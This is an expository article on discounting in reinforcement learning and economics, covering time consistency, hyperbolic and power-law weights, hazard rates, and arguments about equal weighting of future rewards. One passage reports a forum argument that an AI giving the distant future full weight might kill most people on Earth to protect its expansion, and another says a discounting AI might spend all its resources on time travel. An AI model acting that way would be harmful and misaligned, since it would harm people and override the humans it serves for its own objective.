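The agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down as it ages, but it can't change their proportions. One direction is easy to prove, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks plans.

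Conversely, if the ratio between two dates' weights changes depending on when the agent decides, its preference reverses in some environment. In the hyperbolic example, a reward on day 31 has 0.972 times the weight of one on day 30 when the agent decides on day 0, but only 0.833 times when it decides on day 30. If the agent can have either 1 on day 31 or about 0.903 on day 30, which is halfway between these ratios, it prefers to wait when deciding on day 0 but not when deciding on day 30. The same construction works for any change in a ratio.

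The common claim that only geometric discounting is time-consistent holds if the weights depend on delay alone, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. If f(d) is the weight on a reward d steps away, then a date's weight changes from f(d + 1) to f(d) when the agent moves forward one step. Time consistency requires the ratio between these to be the same for every d, so each weight is a fixed multiple γ of the one before. This is geometric discounting, with γ = 1 as the limiting case.

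If weights can depend on the date, an agent can use any set of positive weights and be consistent, as long as it chooses them once and never revises them. It could, for example, give double weight to every Sunday. The power law, the fixed lifetime and the universal discount in the table are all consistent for this reason, as is an undiscounted sum wherever it is well defined.

With date-dependent weights, however, the agent can prefer different actions in the same state at different ages, so an algorithm has to keep track of the date as well as the state. Pitis derived his version of the Bellman equation from axioms that rule this out by assuming that preferences don't depend on the date.

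Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure how much the weights on the remaining dates change at each step, and show that the agent's loss, judged by its original weights, is at most roughly the sum of these changes. For example, if a programmer cuts off geometric weights after N steps to save computation, the loss is at most about the total weight on the N steps after the first cut-off. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 23 out of a possible 63 when N = 100, but 0.004 out of a possible 100 when N = 1,000.

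The bound is uninformative for a sliding window with equal weights. Each step forward adds a new date at full weight, so the bound is at least as large as the most the agent could earn within the window. Lattimore and Hutter also construct problems in which the loss comes very close to their general bound.

### A game against later selves

An agent that knows its preferences will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players, one for each step. Each player chooses a single action and judges the whole outcome by its own weights.

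In one example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and finish, or take 1 and continue to step 2. There it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and then get 3 at step 3. At step 1, the agent weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights the rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

| Plan | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take 4 at once | 2 × 4 = 8 | – |
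| Go on, then take 3 at step 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Go on, then hold out for 3 at step 3 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

A naive agent continues because it expects a value of 9. At step 2 it takes the 3, which leaves the original plan worth only 5. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 immediately, for a value of 8. Working backwards from the last decision in this way is called backward induction.

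A far-sighted agent may also pay to restrict its own choices. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent values the 110 at 15.3 and the 100 at 14.3, so it would pay up to about 1 for a contract that prevents it from taking the 100. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to a recovering alcoholic who pours away the alcohol in the morning, knowing they will be tempted in the evening.

Backward induction needs a last step to start from, which an endless problem doesn't have. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a problem still has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player would gain by deviating alone, whatever has happened before. They assume that there are finitely many actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the total contribution of distant rewards fades to zero.

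There may be more than one equilibrium, though. The button problem with a two-step window has exactly two. In one, the agent presses at any even step if it hasn't pressed yet, and in the other, it does so at any odd step. Each player waits if it expects the next one to press, and otherwise presses immediately, because a later press would fall outside its window. Starting from step 2, the agent gets 1/2 in the first equilibrium and 2/3 in the second. Both are better than the 0 that the naive agent gets.

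The player at step 2 would naturally choose the equilibrium that gives 2/3, but in general it isn't clear how the players should settle on one. Lattimore and Hutter call this problem surprisingly understudied and see it as another reason to use time-consistent weights. They also give an example in which no single set of weights yields the equilibrium policy when the weighted sum of rewards is maximised, so a designer can't always replace the game with a better discount function.

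### Agents that look further ahead as they age

Under power-law discounting, a consistent agent's horizon grows with age. Suppose a reward at step t has weight 1/t². At step 10, a reward ten steps away has a quarter of the weight of an immediate one, because (10/20)² = 1/4. At step 1,000, a reward ten steps away has 98 per cent of the immediate reward's weight.

The exact calculation is easiest with weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), which are almost the same. Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so the weights from step k onward add up to 1/k, because all the other terms cancel. From step 2k onward, they add up to 1/(2k), which is half as much. So at any step k, half of the remaining weight falls in the next k steps, a period as long as the agent's life so far.

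The pump agent therefore behaves differently at different ages. With weights of 1/t², the weight falls by a fraction of about 2/k per step around step k, as if the discount factor were 1 − 2/k. That factor reaches 0.9375, the pump's break-even discount factor, at about step 32. In an exact calculation, the agent leaves a clogged pump alone for its first 30 hours and cleans it from hour 31 onward. It has planned this switch since hour 1, so it isn't changing its mind.

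A growing horizon also encourages exploration. Hutter notes that, for any γ below 1, a geometric agent can get stuck with an inferior slot machine even if it reasons perfectly about its uncertainty. For example, suppose one machine always pays 0.5. Another has a 5 per cent chance of being one that always pays 1, and otherwise it always pays 0. Trying it once reveals which. On average, that trial earns 0.45 less than playing the known machine, but it adds an expected 0.025 to every later reward.

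With γ = 0.9, all later rewards together carry nine times the weight of the present one, so the trial gains 0.225, which is too little to offset the immediate loss, and the agent never tries the machine. With γ = 0.99, the agent would try this machine, but not one with a 0.5 per cent chance of being good. Under weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), later rewards carry k times the weight of the present one at step k. The trial breaks even at step 18, but postponing the loss still helps for a while, and the agent tries the machine by step 37. Under these weights, the agent eventually tries a machine however small its chance of being good.

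Hutter showed that, in a broad class of environments where mistakes are recoverable, agents with such weights eventually do as well as if they had known the environment from the start. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results about a general-purpose learning agent to other time-consistent weights, but only if they decay faster than some geometric sequence. This condition keeps the effective horizon bounded at every age, which rules out power-law weights.

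Legg and Hutter argue that any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They like the power law because it doesn't require the designer to choose a time scale, and because people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead.

The power law avoids a fixed time scale. If the steps were minutes instead of hours, the agent's horizon would still be about as long as its life so far. But the designer still has to choose α, and the half-weight horizon is three times the agent's age when α = 1.5 but only 0.41 times its age when α = 3. The designer also has to decide when the clock starts. Restarting the pump's agent with its clock set back to hour 1 would make it leave a clogged pump alone for another 30 hours.

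The universal discount, 2^(−K(t)), lengthens the horizon much further. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, so bounded rewards have a finite total. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a program that outputs t needs only a fixed number of extra bits to output f(t). Step f(t) therefore has at least a fixed fraction of the weight of step t.

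The weights also depend on how easy a step's number is to describe. Step 1,000,000 has more weight than most of the steps shortly before it, because a shorter program can print a round number. It is hard to see why a designer would want this. K is not computable, so an actual agent could only approximate these weights. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter favoured them because a designer could imitate more short-sighted weightings by scaling down later rewards. By 2006, he was recommending weights of 1/t² instead.

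### When average and discounted values agree

An ageing agent can measure its success by the average of all its rewards so far, or by the discounted value of those still to come. Hutter proved in 2006 that the two measures often agree in the long run. Let w(t) be weights that depend only on the date, and let U(m) be the average of the first m rewards. The normalised discounted value at step k is

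V(k) = [ w(k) r(k) + w(k+1) r(k+1) + … ] / [ w(k) + w(k+1) + … ]

Dividing by the total weight makes V(k) a weighted average of future rewards. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and positive weights that never increase and have a finite sum. If U(m) and V(k) both have limits as m and k grow, the limits are equal. The discount factor stays fixed here while the agent's age grows, whereas in the results on Blackwell optimality, γ approaches 1.

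The theorem holds for any stream of bounded rewards, whether or not it comes from an MDP, as long as both limits exist. Often only one does. The table shows three streams of 1s and 0s.

| Rewards | Average so far | Geometric value | Value with weights 1/(t(t + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | approaches 1/2 | alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ) | approaches 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | approaches 1/2 | keeps swinging from near 0 to near 1 | approaches 1/2 |
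| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 | keeps swinging from near 0 to near 1 | keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 |

At the start of a very long run, an agent with geometric discounting gives little weight to rewards after that run, so its value never converges. Hutter measures how far ahead an agent looks with the quasi-horizon, which is the total remaining weight divided by the present weight. If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to age, then V has a limit whenever U does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, then U has a limit whenever V does. For power-law weights it grows in proportion to age, so either both limits exist or neither does. With weights of 1/(t ln² t) it grows faster than that, and the value of the doubling runs approaches 1/2 even though their average never converges.

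The theorem can fail if the weights are allowed to increase. For example, if the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the weights are close to zero on every odd step, the discounted value is close to 0 although the average is 1/2. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the universal discount, whose weights go up and down.

The theorem also doesn't imply that agents with different weights behave alike, because it compares two measures of the same stream of rewards, and these agents may produce different streams. For example, with γ = 0.9 the pump agent's average and discounted values both settle at 1, although cleaning would raise the average to 1.36.

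### Combining objectives with different discount factors

Time inconsistency can also appear when every discount factor is geometric. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

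| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the agent faces the same choice with the same values every day, so it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

Seen from today, a day of play tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent plans to work. When tomorrow comes, it resets both weights to 1, compares 0.5 with 0.3, and plays instead. It can avoid this change of plan by carrying the weights forward, so that after one day play keeps a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. The agent then plays once and works from then on, as planned.

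Under this solution, the reward for playing depends on how long the agent has been running and on its current state and action. Pitis proves that some dependence on history is unavoidable when the objectives have different discount factors. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency, and to be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual objective is. If the weights can't depend on history, the combined value must be a fixed weighted sum of the individual values. A one-step delay must affect both sides of this equation equally, so each objective's discount factor must equal the combined one.

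If the agent can remember its history, the solution is cheap. It stores one extra number for each objective and multiplies it by that objective's discount factor at every step. (All of these numbers can be rescaled together without changing the agent's choices.)

But if the agent carries the weights forward, the most patient objective gradually dominates. Relative to work, the weight on play is multiplied by 5/9 each day, leaving about 0.3 per cent of it after ten days. If a household robot served two people with different discount factors, the less patient one would soon have almost no influence. Pitis objects more generally that a perfectly consistent agent follows its first-step preferences for ever, even if the preferences of the people it serves change.

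As a compromise, Pitis proposes historical discounting, which gradually returns the stored weights to current preferences at a rate set by η. The agent keeps to its first plan when η = 1 and follows only its current preferences at each step when η = 0. He tests this in a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to value play only once every ten days. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every ten days. By the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for the original plan and 2.635 with η = 0.

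None of this is necessary if every objective has the same discount factor, because their rewards can then be added. Pitis points out that the conflict would also disappear if there were an objectively correct time preference to apply to all of them, but leaves open whether one exists.

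## Should rewards predicted equally well count equally?

One candidate for an objectively correct time preference is to have none. On this view, a later reward should count for less only if it is less certain or the agent has less influence over it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that maximises expected reward already allows for uncertainty, because it multiplies each possible reward by its probability.
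2. Every good reason to give a later reward less weight is a form of uncertainty or of lost influence.
3. The date of a reward is not, by itself, a reason to give it less weight.
4. Therefore, if an agent can predict and influence two rewards equally well, it should weight them equally, whatever their dates.

Rewards also need no special weight to account for the agent losing influence over them. A reward that the agent can't affect adds the same amount to every policy's expected total, so it doesn't change how the policies compare. If a repair has a one-in-ten chance of still making a difference next year, its expected benefit next year is already a tenth of the full benefit.

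Few people would dispute that expected values allow for uncertainty. People disagree about whether anything other than uncertainty could justify discounting, and someone who simply prefers earlier rewards will say that it can.

### From Jevons to Ramsey

The economist Stanley Jevons, in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), asked how a person should spread a stock of food over several days. Under the best plan, a little more food would be worth the same on every day after two adjustments:

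v₁p₁q₁ = v₂p₂q₂ = v₃p₃q₃ = …

Here v is the benefit of a little more food on a given day, p is the probability of getting it, and q is a factor for how far off the day is. Jevons wrote that q should "always be unity", so that only the probability reduces the weight of a future pleasure. He added that no human mind works this way, because people always feel a future pleasure less strongly than a present one.

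Jevons's example is a ship that is short of food on a voyage of between ten and thirty days. He gives no figures, but suppose that the crew has 20 kilograms of food and that the benefit of a little more on any day is inversely proportional to that day's ration. Suppose also that the chance of still being at sea falls in equal steps after day 10, from 20/21 on day 11 to 1/21 on day 30. Each ration should then be proportional to the chance that the crew will need it. The crew plans to eat 1 kilogram a day for ten days, 0.52 on day 20 and 0.05 on day 30. A crew that also discounted the benefit of food by 5 per cent for each day of delay would eat 1.6 kilograms on day 1 and leave 0.32 for day 20.

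Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital*, also separated risk from delay. He valued a one-in-ten chance of £100 at about £10 and a one-in-a-hundred chance at about £1, and he treated the deduction as a premium for risk, unrelated to interest. He argued that what we will experience in a year affects us as much as what we experience today, because it is part of the same continuous life, and so deserves equal weight in our planning.

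The philosopher Henry Sidgwick applied the idea to other people's happiness. In a passage on the website Quotewise, given in modernised wording, he says that from a universal point of view, the value of people's happiness can't depend on when they live. His one exception is that our effects on later people, and even their existence, are more uncertain. His principle about individuals, quoted in the Utilitarianism.net profile *Henry Sidgwick*, has the same form. He says that one person's good matters as much as another's unless more good is likely to occur in one of the two cases.

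Pigou (1932) concluded in *The Economics of Welfare* that the state should protect the future "in some degree" against "our irrational discounting" and against our preference for ourselves over our descendants. A review from the IMF (2017) calls this concern the most relevant part of his thought today. But Pigou's sentence combines discounting by date, as when people save too little for their own old age, with discounting by person, as when they put themselves before their grandchildren. People who discount by person might also put themselves before strangers alive today. The equal-weight argument addresses only discounting by date, and Pigou asks for less than equal weight when he writes "in some degree."

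Ramsey called discounting indefensible and wrote that it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". His model assumes a society that lasts for ever without changing in size. With no risk of extinction, a discount on later enjoyment can only express a preference for having it sooner, so his criticism applies to pure time preference but not to discounting for risk.

Ramsey had earlier expressed a different view in a talk to the Apostles, a private discussion society. He said he applied perspective to time as well as space, and that the eventual cooling of the world had a present value of "almost nothing" at compound interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* says nobody can tell whether he had changed his mind by 1928 or was only writing more formally for a journal.

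Apart from Böhm-Bawerk's remark about the continuity of a life, these passages contain little argument that date alone is irrelevant. Sidgwick thinks the point is clear, and Jevons and Ramsey treat impatience as a human weakness.

### The debate about artificial agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, applied the argument to artificial agents in a 2008 post now on the forum LessWrong. He accepted discounting for inflation, for other investments the money could have gone into, and for catastrophes that might destroy the benefit. He objected to an agent caring less about events only because they happen later. At 5 per cent a year, a century of discounting multiplies an event's weight by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1/169. Sparing one person from torture today would then outweigh sparing 168 people a century later. At the same rate, saving one person from being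 burned at the stake in 1600 would have justified burning more than 1.2 billion people in 2008.

Yudkowsky also criticised giving an AI a horizon of a thousand years, because such an AI would willingly let the galaxy explode in year 1,001. One reply was that people don't want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, so an AI that had to satisfy them in year 1,000 would prevent the explosion anyway. This reply works only if the people in year 1,000 know what is coming.

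He credited Carl Shulman with the further argument that an AI that discounts at 5 per cent a year might spend all its resources trying to travel back in time, because it would value benefits in the distant past enormously. Another commenter asked whether an AI with no discount rate wouldn't similarly spend everything trying to escape the end of the universe. Both agents let an enormous value outweigh a tiny chance of success, so the example doesn't count against discounting in particular.

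In later discussions on the forum, Tim Tyler turned the argument into advice for designers. Agents discount because they age and may die, and because the distant future is hard to predict and influence. Tyler called this discounting instrumental, meaning it serves the agent's goals without being one of them. The right amount changes with the agent's situation. An agent that becomes better at forecasting or less likely to die should look further ahead, and a discount rate built into its ultimate goals would prevent this. Tyler therefore wanted designers to specify what they ultimately want and let the agent work out how much to discount.

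Tyler's main opponent replied that some discounting might be fundamental. Requiring an agent to value a life one year away the same whenever it makes the judgement allows any fixed discount factor. To get a factor of 1, we also have to assume that a life next year and a life in 101 years have the same value today, and the opponent saw no argument for that beyond assertion. He added that an AI that takes its values from people would inherit their impatience, and that its discount rate might change as human lifespans changed. Tyler answered that machines should make up for human short-sightedness instead of copying it.

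The opponent also described an agent that plays go in a coffee shop for ever, gaining 1 for each win and losing 1 for each loss. It wins 70 per cent of its games if it plays one an hour, and 60 per cent if it plays three. Fast play therefore earns 0.6 an hour and slow play 0.4, so the average reward is enough to choose between them. But the agent can also take lessons. Each week of lessons reduces its reward by 50 and takes up a week of play, but turns 1 per cent of its remaining losses into wins. Like the immortal worker who never takes a holiday, the agent never returns to the coffee shop, because over endless time one more week of lessons always gains more reward than it loses.

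Either discounting or a risk of death solves this problem. If the agent plays round the clock and has a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, it does best to take lessons for about four years and then play for the rest of its life, even if it values early and late wins equally. The two sides also agreed that a fixed discount rate is the wrong way to model the risk of death when the agent's choices affect that risk.

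Tyler suggested a way to tell the two kinds of discounting apart. If an agent discounts less after moving to a safer life, that is evidence that its discounting was a response to risk. If its discounting doesn't change, some of it may be fundamental. Another commenter objected that the test shows whether the agent is rational, not whether all of its discounting is instrumental. Tyler then suggested working out how much discounting the risks justify and attributing any remainder to fundamental preference. This is a better test, but it requires good estimates of the risks.

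Another LessWrong post, *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, argues that ordinary discount rates make the distant future almost worthless. Its example is a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light. The value produced each year is proportional to the number of stars reached, which at first grows as t², where t is the time in years. Its discount rate, based on investment returns, halves the weight of value every ten years, so year t contributes in proportion to t² × 2^(−t/10).

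The first ten years contribute 3.3 per cent of the total and the later years 96.7 per cent, but the post reverses these figures. Its broader conclusion still holds. About 97 per cent of the total falls within the first century and all but about 0.01 per cent within the first two, whereas reaching the edge of the galaxy takes 50,000 years. The post also considers people who live through 100 subjective years per calendar year and discount by subjective time. For them, all but about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the total does fall within the first ten years.

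The post also warns against giving the distant future full weight. If an AI did this, the future could outweigh every present concern, and the AI might kill most people on Earth because they threatened its expansion.

One reply questioned whether you can infer people's values from investment returns. Some investors might value later gains less for their own sake, discounting them at exactly the market rate. Others might care only about something they will buy in the distant future, but still prefer to get money early because it has longer to grow. Both groups would make the same investments in the meantime, so you can't infer what either group ultimately values from the market rate. Another commenter said they preferred a benefit now to the same benefit in a hundred years, mainly because they might not be alive then.

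### Discounting as a risk of not surviving

The engineer's reading of γ follows from how likely each reward is to arrive. Suppose that the hazard rate, the probability per step that the process ends, is always 1 − γ. The present reward r₀ is certain. The reward r₁ arrives if the process survives once, with probability γ, and rₖ arrives if it survives k times, with probability γᵏ. The expected undiscounted sum is therefore

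r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

This is the discounted sum, although the agent gives every reward it receives equal weight. If the rewards are random, each r is the expected reward given that the process survives.

The same calculation converts a discount factor into a mean lifetime. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives 19 periods for a factor of 0.95. This excludes the present period, so the agent receives 20 rewards on average, or 1/(1 − 0.95).

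*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a controller that adjusts an industrial process every hour. The process has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years (about 175,200 hours), so γ, its hourly survival probability, has to be 0.7^(1/175,200), or about 0.999998. If γ were 0.99, the process would last about four days on average. The paper concludes that engineers should normally use discount factors extremely close to 1.

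A designer who has already modelled the risk should not discount for it again. Suppose the pump from earlier has a 4 per cent chance of failing permanently each hour. If the model or the training data includes these failures, a reward k hours away already has an expected weight of 0.96ᵏ. Discounting by another factor of 0.96 per hour changes the weight to 0.96²ᵏ, or about 0.92ᵏ. The agent cleans a clogged pump when the combined factor is above 0.9375, so it cleans the pump if the risk is counted once but not if it is counted twice.

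Two discount factors are appropriate if they represent different things. An owner who faces a 4 per cent hazard and could also earn interest elsewhere should allow for both. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) make a similar distinction for promised payments. Doubt that a promise will be kept reduces the value of a later payment, and pure time preference reduces it further.

Discounting can also favour quick success over likely success, as described earlier, but only if episodes can end early. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* proves that if every episode lasts exactly H steps and the only reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's score by γ^H and leaves their order unchanged. For episodes that can end early, it shows that a discount factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the resulting error in the success probability below ξ. For episodes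 of up to 100 steps and an error of one percentage point, this minimum is about 0.9999.

If the risk depends on what the agent does, the discount factor has to vary too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies agents that an outside party may stop, with a probability that depends on the agents' accumulated costs. Its algorithm estimates those costs and uses the resulting probability of continuing as a discount factor that changes during the episode.

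*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models survival separately from γ, with a probability of continuing that depends on the state and action. It replaces a survival requirement at every step with a single requirement on the discounted average. This is simpler, but a machine that is certain to fail can still meet the requirement. For example, if a machine is certain to run for 300 steps and then stop, its discounted average survival with γ = 0.99 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95.1 per cent, which meets a 95 per cent requirement.

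### When the agent doesn't know the hazard rate

Using a constant γ means assuming that the agent knows the risk exactly. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) showed that uncertainty about the risk changes the shape of the weights.

For example, suppose that a process has either a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of ending at each step, and the agent considers both equally likely. The chance of surviving one step is (0.99 + 0.80)/2, or 89.5 per cent. The chance of surviving ten is (0.99¹⁰ + 0.80¹⁰)/2, or about 51 per cent. If the agent survives those ten steps, the probability that the process has the 1 per cent chance of ending rises to about 89 per cent. Later steps therefore look safer than early ones, so the weights fall more slowly as the delay grows.

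Sozou worked in continuous time, where a known hazard rate μ gives a survival probability of e^(−μt), the continuous form of γᵗ. If the agent is uncertain about μ, it averages this probability over the possible values. Suppose that its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, which makes low rates more likely than high ones. Then

chance of surviving to t = ∫ (1/κ)e^(−μ/κ) × e^(−μt) dμ = 1/(1 + κt)

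This is the hyperbolic weight from earlier. The table compares a known hazard rate of 0.1 with an unknown one whose mean is 0.1.

| Delay t | Weight with a known hazard rate | Weight with an unknown hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.091 |

At a delay of 100, the unknown hazard gives a weight about 2,000 times as large, although the average hazard rate is the same.

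*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the weight 1/(1 + t/β)^α for beliefs about the hazard rate that follow a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential distribution (α = 1). When α is greater than 1, very low hazard rates are less likely and the weights have a finite total. Lattimore and Hutter's earlier suggestion of raising the hyperbolic formula to a power slightly above 1 therefore corresponds to a slightly different belief about the hazard rate.

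Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) applied Sozou's result to reinforcement learning in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. In their model, the environment draws a hazard rate at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed throughout. They show that every policy has the same value in this model as in a hazard-free one with matching discount weights. Training with those weights can therefore prepare an agent for risks that are absent from its training environment. Their algorithm learns values for many ordinary discount factors at once and combines them into an approximate hyperbolic value. This works because a hyperbolic weight is an average of geometric ones. With κ = 1, for instance, 1/(1 + t) is the average of γᵗ over all γ from 0 to 1.

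In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take a stranger's offer of $1 million now over $1.1 million tomorrow, because they doubt the stranger will return, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. An agent that learns from surviving doesn't make the preference reversal described earlier, although these choices resemble it. If its initial beliefs about the hazard have mean κ, then after it survives for s days their mean is κ/(1 + κs). In the earlier choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31, κ was 0.2. After 30 days it falls to 0.2/7, or about 0.029. The 110 is then worth 110/1.029, or about 107, so the agent waits as it planned. It would reverse only if it ignored what it had learned and started again with κ = 0.2 on day 30. An unknown hazard can therefore explain the hyperbolic shape of people's weights, but it doesn't by itself justify a change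 of plan when the hazard stays fixed.

The same issue affects learning algorithms. Moghimi and colleagues call Fedus and colleagues' approach time-inconsistent and report that their own time-consistent method outperforms it.

### Forecast accuracy and the value of a reward

An agent can be uncertain about more than survival. It may be sure that a reward will arrive but unsure how large it will be, and "predicted equally well" could then mean several things. The calculation below is a reconstruction of what the argument needs and doesn't come from any of the writers above.

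Suppose an agent forecasts a reward of 10. The forecast is unbiased but noisy, and before making it the agent considered all reward sizes equally likely. The expected reward is 10 whether the typical error is 1 or 100. An agent that maximises an expected sum gives both forecasts the same weight, so inaccuracy alone is no reason to discount.

Usually the agent does know something in advance. Suppose that rewards of this kind average m, with a variance of σ² between cases, and that the forecast F adds independent noise with variance τ². If both are normally distributed, the expected reward given the forecast is

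m + λ(F − m), where λ = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

The reliability of the forecast, λ, is the share of the variation in forecasts that comes from real differences in reward. It runs from 0 for a worthless forecast to 1 for a perfect one. If two plans have forecasts F and F′ with the same λ and m, their expected rewards differ by λ(F − F′), so the same difference in forecasts means a smaller difference in expected reward when the forecasts are less reliable.

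For example, suppose that rewards at steps 1 and 50 both average 10 with a variance of 4. The agent has to choose between two plans:

| | Forecast at step 1 | Forecast at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 12 | 5 |
| Plan B | 8 | 15 |

At step 1, the noise has a variance of 1, so λ = 0.8 and A's expected lead is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If the noise at step 50 has a variance of 12, then λ = 0.25 and B's expected lead is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the agent chooses A. If the forecast for step 50 were as reliable as the one for step 1, B's expected lead would be 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the agent would choose B.

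Differences between forecasts therefore get equal weight at both dates if the forecasts are equally reliable and the agent gives no weight to the date itself. An agent with a pure time preference of 2 per cent per step would multiply B's lead of 8 by 0.98⁴⁹, or about 0.37. This reduces the lead to 3.0, less than A's 3.2, so the agent would choose A even though the forecasts are equally reliable. Reliability and time preference are separate factors, like Jevons's p and q, and improving the forecasts doesn't determine what the time preference should be.

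Forecasts with equal error can also differ in reliability. With a noise variance of 4 at both dates, λ is 0.5 if the rewards have a variance of 4, but 0.9 if they have a variance of 36. So if the typical error is the same at both dates but rewards vary more at the distant one, a difference between distant forecasts can deserve more weight than the same difference between near ones.

Discounting is a poor substitute for this adjustment because it shrinks a reward towards zero, whereas an unreliable forecast should move towards the average. If rewards average 8 and the forecast of 10 is uninformative, the agent should expect 8. If the forecaster has already made the adjustment, the agent shouldn't make it again, for the same reason that it shouldn't discount twice for the risk of failure.

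### Impatience as a basic taste

A critic can accept all of these calculations and still prefer earlier rewards. No forecast can show that someone is mistaken to prefer a pleasant evening today to an equally pleasant and equally certain one next year. Rawat notes that economists treat the discount factor as a basic part of a person's preferences, whereas people who build learning agents often treat it as a setting to tune. If preferences are basic, the view that a reward's date alone doesn't matter is also just a preference.

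Observed behaviour doesn't refute the critic either. Sozou's account assumes that people value a delayed reward at its expected value. As *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out, this assumption rules out a plain dislike of waiting. A good fit to people's choices therefore can't show that they have no such dislike. High interest rates can't show that people do dislike waiting, because investors who care only about a distant purchase would accept the same rates.

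A defender of equal weight can reply that a preference about the timing of one's own rewards doesn't extend to other people's. Preferring to take my own holiday this year gives me no reason to count a stranger's pain for less because it comes in a hundred years. Lowering the discount rate only postpones the problem. At 0.1 per cent a year, one person today counts about as much as 1.1 people a century from now, and about as much as 22,000 people 10,000 years from now.

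This reply is persuasive for an agent that serves many people over a long time, but it relies on a moral view about impartiality that facts about prediction can't establish. The critic is right about an agent that serves one person with a settled preference for earlier rewards. The argument shows that accuracy gives no reason to discount equally reliable forecasts, but it doesn't rule out other reasons.

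### The return of infinite totals

Equal weight also brings back the infinite totals that discounting removes. A risk of ending can remove them too, but only if the agent is confident enough that the rewards won't last. Even a tiny chance that the hazard rate is zero makes the expected total of a steady reward infinite, as with the earlier pump that might run for ever. The total is also infinite under the exponential distribution over hazard rates that produces hyperbolic weights. A rate of exactly zero has no probability under that distribution, but very low rates are likely enough to make the average lifetime infinite.

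Tyler thought that worrying about infinite series was a distraction, because the universe will probably not support agents forever and designers actually have to decide whether to look ahead 10 years or 10,000. Yudkowsky answered that people should find better mathematics instead of caring less about the future. Tyler's opponent thought this deserved a serious response, but preferred to keep discounting until the better mathematics existed.

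A divergent sum isn't evidence that rewards in year 1,000 matter less than rewards today. *Economic Model Predictive Control* similarly calls it unsatisfactory to justify discounting only by the need for a finite total, because this leaves the meaning of the discount factor unexplained. Still, anyone who defends equal weighting needs an objective that an agent can use. Average reward and the overtaking criterion both avoid discounting distant rewards, but each has gaps, and the impossibility theorems show that no explicit rule can remove them all while keeping the usual requirements. For endless tasks, the conclusion that equally predictable rewards deserve equal weight therefore doesn't fully specify an objective.

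### Rewards that the agent can reinvest

Money is a common example of something worth having early. At 5 per cent interest, £100 today becomes £105 next year, so even a person with no time preference should take £100 now over £104 in a year. Robinson's *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes two competing principles for setting the rate at which governments discount future consequences. Economists usually base such rates either on what capital could earn elsewhere or on how much people prefer earlier consumption.

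The defender can accept that early money is better, because money is useful for what it buys. Böhm-Bawerk similarly held that present goods are usually worth more than future goods of the same kind, although present and future experiences have equal claims on our planning. An agent can include its savings in the state and receive reward only for what the savings eventually provide. The agent's forecasts then include the advantage of early money, without a discount factor on the final benefit.

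But this solution can lead an equal-weight agent to save for ever. Suppose that a charity can spend its fund on clean water for 100 families this year, or invest the fund at 5 per cent and supply 105 families next year. If each family counts equally, the charity should wait. Next year it faces the same choice and waits again, so it never supplies any water. A 3 per cent yearly risk of losing the fund doesn't change this, because 1.05 × 0.97 is greater than 1. With a 6 per cent risk, the product is 0.987, so the charity should spend now.

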